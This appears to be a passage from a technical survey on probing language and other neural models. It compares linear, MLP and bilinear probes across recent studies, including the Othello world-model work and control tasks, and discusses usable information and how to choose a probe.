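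The average gain was slightly larger on medical questions. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probed four language models for whether an answer to an exam question is correct. They paired each of 500 questions with a right and a wrong answer, and used another language model to rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100. Linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on textbook prose and about 0.095 lower on the other styles. Using an MLP instead raised the AUROC by 0.037 on average. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, the MLP's confidence interval overlapped the linear probe's.

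Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear, which fits the small average gain. The overlapping intervals add little support, since with 100 test questions each interval is about 0.12 wide and could overlap even if the true gain were several hundredths. The choice of linear probe mattered at least as much as the switch to an MLP. On clinical shorthand, logistic regression scored 0.070 lower than a linear probe whose weights were the difference between the two classes' average activations.

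In four audio models, MLP probes were slightly less accurate on average than linear probes at identifying speaking style. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, such as happy or whispered. They averaged each model's activations over time and tested each probe on a speaker it had not been trained on. At the best layers, linear probes identified the style with 82% to 85% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Across 19 layers, the MLP's accuracy minus the linear probe's ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 percentage points, with a mean of −1.0.

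One result from Koduru and colleagues casts doubt on their inference that the linear probes are close to the ceiling of what any probe could decode. In Chroma 4B, the linear probe and the MLP reached only 57% and 56% where the audio signal enters the main network, but 80% and 79% twelve layers later. Layers cannot add information about how a recording sounds, so unless the later layer has another source of audio, the missing information was already present at the entrance and both probes failed to decode it. Averaging over time may be part of the reason. It is a linear map whose kernel contains every pattern that averages to zero over the clip, such as a coordinate that rises above zero and then falls equally far below it. No probe fitted to the averages can detect such a pattern.

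Where a researcher probes can matter much more than whether the probe is linear. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They fitted probes to captions of up to five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", and tested them on copies of those captions with one spatial relation changed, for example from "on" to "beneath". The score was the share of changed captions for which the probe predicted the new relation, minus the 1/16 expected from guessing among 16 relations.

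| What the probe received | Score |
|---|---|
| Activation at the end of the caption, linear probe | 0.066 |
| Activation at the end of the caption, MLP | 0.086 |
| Word counts of the caption, linear probe | 0.359 |
| Activation at the relation word, linear probe | 0.930 |

The highest possible score is 0.938, but word counts fall well short because most captions contain several relations and the counts don't show which is the target. When Garg and Shani cut each caption to the sentence with the change, word counts reached the maximum, while a linear probe at the end of the caption scored 0.487. The relation word is therefore easy to identify at its own position but much harder to read from the single vector CLIP uses to represent the caption. Using an MLP instead of a linear probe barely helps.

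### Comparing a state with a candidate

The largest gap between linear and nonlinear probes in these studies comes from a different kind of question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, studied versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that work through maths problems in a series of activation vectors, or states, instead of text. They asked whether the model would be right if it stopped reasoning and answered immediately, which depends only on the state, and whether a given number, the candidate, appears in the problem's reference solution. Besides linear probes and MLPs, they tested their own reader, a small transformer that processes the state together with the question and the candidate.

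| Question | Model | Linear probe | MLP | Transformer reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right if it stopped now? (AUROC) | GPT-2 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.830 |
| | Llama | 0.764 | 0.851 | 0.821 |
| Number in the solution? (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 50.1% | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| | Llama | 50.1% | 62.7% | 74.2% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time on the second question, so the linear probe learned nothing useful. The design of the question is enough to explain this, whether or not the states store numbers in a nonlinear form. Half of the candidates come from the right solution and half from solutions to other problems, and Wang and colleagues matched the two groups so that the same numbers are equally common in both. The answer depends on whether the candidate and the state belong together. A candidate alone gives no clue to it because of the matching, and neither does a state alone, because true and false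 candidates are equally common for each state.

A linear probe given a state h and a candidate c computes w·h + u·c + b, which cannot test whether h and c match. Suppose each is a single number, 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they are equal. This is the XOR problem again, and a linear probe fails at it even though h is the number itself. A probe that computes the product hc can answer correctly, because hc is 1 when the two numbers are equal and −1 when they differ.

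To rise above chance, the MLP had to combine the state h with the candidate c. A probe that processes them separately, even nonlinearly, gives a score of the form f(h) + g(c), where f and g can be large neural networks. The average score is the same for true and false candidates, because neither h nor c alone is associated with the answer. By the same Jensen's inequality argument as in the theorem on linear guardedness, such a score cannot beat a constant prediction under any convex loss.

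In another test, Wang and colleagues confirmed that this question can require a nonlinear probe even when the encoding is linear. They built artificial states that encode whole numbers linearly, and an MLP answered the question about candidates with 98.2% accuracy. By the argument above, a linear probe would have stayed at chance.

The question about stopping is a better test of how the states encode information, because it involves no candidate. On this question the MLP gained only 0.010 in AUROC on GPT-2 but 0.087 on Llama, so some of the information in Llama's states about its success seems to need a nonlinear readout. The transformer reader did slightly worse than the MLP here, which suggests that its advantage on the other question came from better comparisons rather than from extracting more from the state.

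It is still unknown how much of the 18-point gain on GPT-2 comes from the comparison alone. A bilinear probe could settle this. It computes hᵀMc, where h is the state, c is the candidate and M is a fitted matrix. For any fixed candidate, this is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, so anything the probe recovered would be linearly encoded in the state. If an MLP did better still, and both probes had enough data, the further gain would be evidence of nonlinear encoding.

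Wang and colleagues also apply rank-nullity to monitoring in general. A monitor that receives only a linear compression of a message cannot detect changes that lie in the compression's kernel.

### The Othello board

In a well-known earlier case, the result also depended on how researchers framed the question. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves as input. They then probed its activations to find whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probes had an error rate of about 20%, compared with 1.7% for the best MLPs. On an untrained network the MLP's error was about 25%, so its success depended on what the model had learned. These results suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

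Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg revised this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when sm = 1 and white when sm = −1. Suppose the activation stores m and s in separate directions, and the two are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Black and white discs then have the same average activation, so a linear probe can't distinguish them, although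 it can still recognise empty squares. An MLP probe can distinguish them by multiplying s by m. A linear probe fitted only to positions where it is black's turn would also work, because s is then constant.

The MLP's success was therefore good evidence that the model tracked the board, but not that it stored the board nonlinearly. The nonlinear step combined two variables that can each be linearly encoded, as in the question about candidate numbers. When an MLP beats a linear probe, the target may be a product or comparison of simpler variables, which is worth checking.

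### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also score well because of what it learns from its labels, regardless of what the network has computed. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can predict the tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, linear probes and MLPs predicted parts of speech about equally well, but the MLPs were much better at predicting the random tags and so had lower selectivity. Hernandez and Andreas used the same kind of control, with arbitrary tags, to check their low-dimensional probes.

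In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) applied a variant of this test to function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the activations can make the model perform the task without examples. To check whether the answer was already readable before this intervention, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to earlier layers' activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, function vectors worked but the logit lens failed, meaning that the right token was in its top ten less than 10% of the time at every layer.

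Nadaf then trained an MLP to predict the answers, and an identical MLP to predict shuffled answers as a control. An answer counted as readable if it was among the MLP's top ten guesses at least 10% of the time and the MLP beat the control by at least five percentage points. By this standard, the MLP closed five of the ten gaps. The clearest success was naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where top-ten accuracy was 8% for the logit lens, 91% for the MLP and 35% for the control.

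A trained linear probe, which learns its own weights, might have closed the same five gaps, so they don't show that the information was encoded nonlinearly. Nadaf tried only two readouts before the MLP: the logit lens, whose weights are fixed, and a version of it that first rescales and shifts each coordinate.

The control was most useful for the task of naming an object's colour. The right colour was among the MLP probe's top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time across the six models, but the control scored 88% to 99% and beat the MLP probe in every model. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can include nearly all of them in its top ten without using the activation. The control may have scored higher because shuffling assigned the colours evenly, whereas some real colours were probably too rare to learn.

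This control result prevented six false positives, but it also made it hard for the test to detect any colour information. To beat the control by five points, the MLP would have needed a top-ten accuracy of at least 93% in every model, and more than 100% in three of them. Three of the five unread gaps concern object colour, so those three are only weak evidence that the information is missing. Scoring only the top guess would have been a fairer test.

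The MLP also failed on answers that the logit lens could read. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens had the right capital in its top ten for 93% of countries, while the MLP did so for none. Each task had fewer than 100 different inputs, and Nadaf tested the MLP on inputs absent from its training data, so most of the capitals it needed had probably never appeared among its training labels. The same problem may explain the fourth unread gap, on synonyms. The fifth gap concerns first letters in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the MLP scored 33% and the control 31%. This is the best candidate for information that the MLP could not read, though a larger probe or more data might still find it.

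### Usable information

Mutual information counts everything that an activation reveals about a variable, however hard it is to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues defined a version that depends on which probes are allowed. Let V be a family of probes that output probabilities, such as all linear probes or all MLPs of a given size. Let H_V(z) be the lowest average log loss that a member of V can achieve on the variable z without access to the activation h, and H_V(z | h) the lowest it can achieve with access. The usable information is the difference,

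I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

If V contains every possible probe, the usable information equals the mutual information. In the XOR example, where z is the product of two independent random signs, the activation contains 1 bit of usable information for quadratic probes and none for linear ones. When an activation linearly guards a variable, the usable information for linear probes is zero. For a numerical variable z and linear predictions with normal errors of fixed variance, log loss is squared error up to a scale and a constant, so the usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of z.

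Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, although mutual information cannot. In Alain and Bengio's experiment, for example, the random layers added no information about the digits but made more of the existing information usable by a linear probe. Linear probe accuracy can therefore rise through a network without violating the data-processing inequality.

Under this definition, the information that only MLPs can extract is the usable information for MLPs minus the usable information for linear probes. If the MLP family includes every linear probe, this difference cannot be negative, but the measured difference can be, as with the student misconceptions, because a probe trained on limited data may be far from the best in its family.

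### How powerful should a probe be?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. Let H(z) be the entropy of z, the average number of bits needed to specify it. The average log loss of any probe on new data is at least the uncertainty about z that remains once h is known, so

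I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − (the probe's average log loss).

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, restricting the probe to a simple one only makes the estimate worse. The argument for more expressive probes is strongest when testing claims that information is absent. For example, after linear erasure, MLPs could still recover much of the information that linear probes no longer could. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white discs on the Othello model might have concluded that it did not track the board.

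The main objection is that mutual information reveals little about what a network has computed. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer's activations almost surely identify the prompt. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score at every layer, even in a random network, and the score would describe the prompts rather than the network. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this problem themselves, noting that a representation cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does.

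Supporters of simple probes want to know what the network has made easy to use. Their best argument is that attention heads and MLP neurons begin by computing weighted sums of the (normalized) activation, so the next layer can pick up a linearly readable variable in one step. If a linear probe can read a variable from a trained network but not from its input or from a random network, training has made that variable more accessible. When a large MLP probe succeeds, the probe may have computed the variable itself.

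Information can be easy for a network to use even if a linear probe can't recover it. A layer applies nonlinear functions to its weighted sums, and attention multiplies queries by keys, which could let a network compare a state with a candidate. A small MLP or a bilinear probe may therefore be a better model of what the next layer can do than a linear probe is. The definition of usable information lets researchers choose the family V to match the part of the network they are studying.

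The choice of probe should therefore depend on the claim. To argue that a variable is missing, researchers should use the strongest probes available, train them on enough data, and check that they can detect the variable when it is present. A claim that the network has made a variable accessible calls for a restricted family of probes, with a control task and an untrained network for comparison. Neither kind of evidence shows that the network uses the variable. In the Othello work, evidence of use came from interventions in which both teams edited the activations to change the board that their probes read, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.
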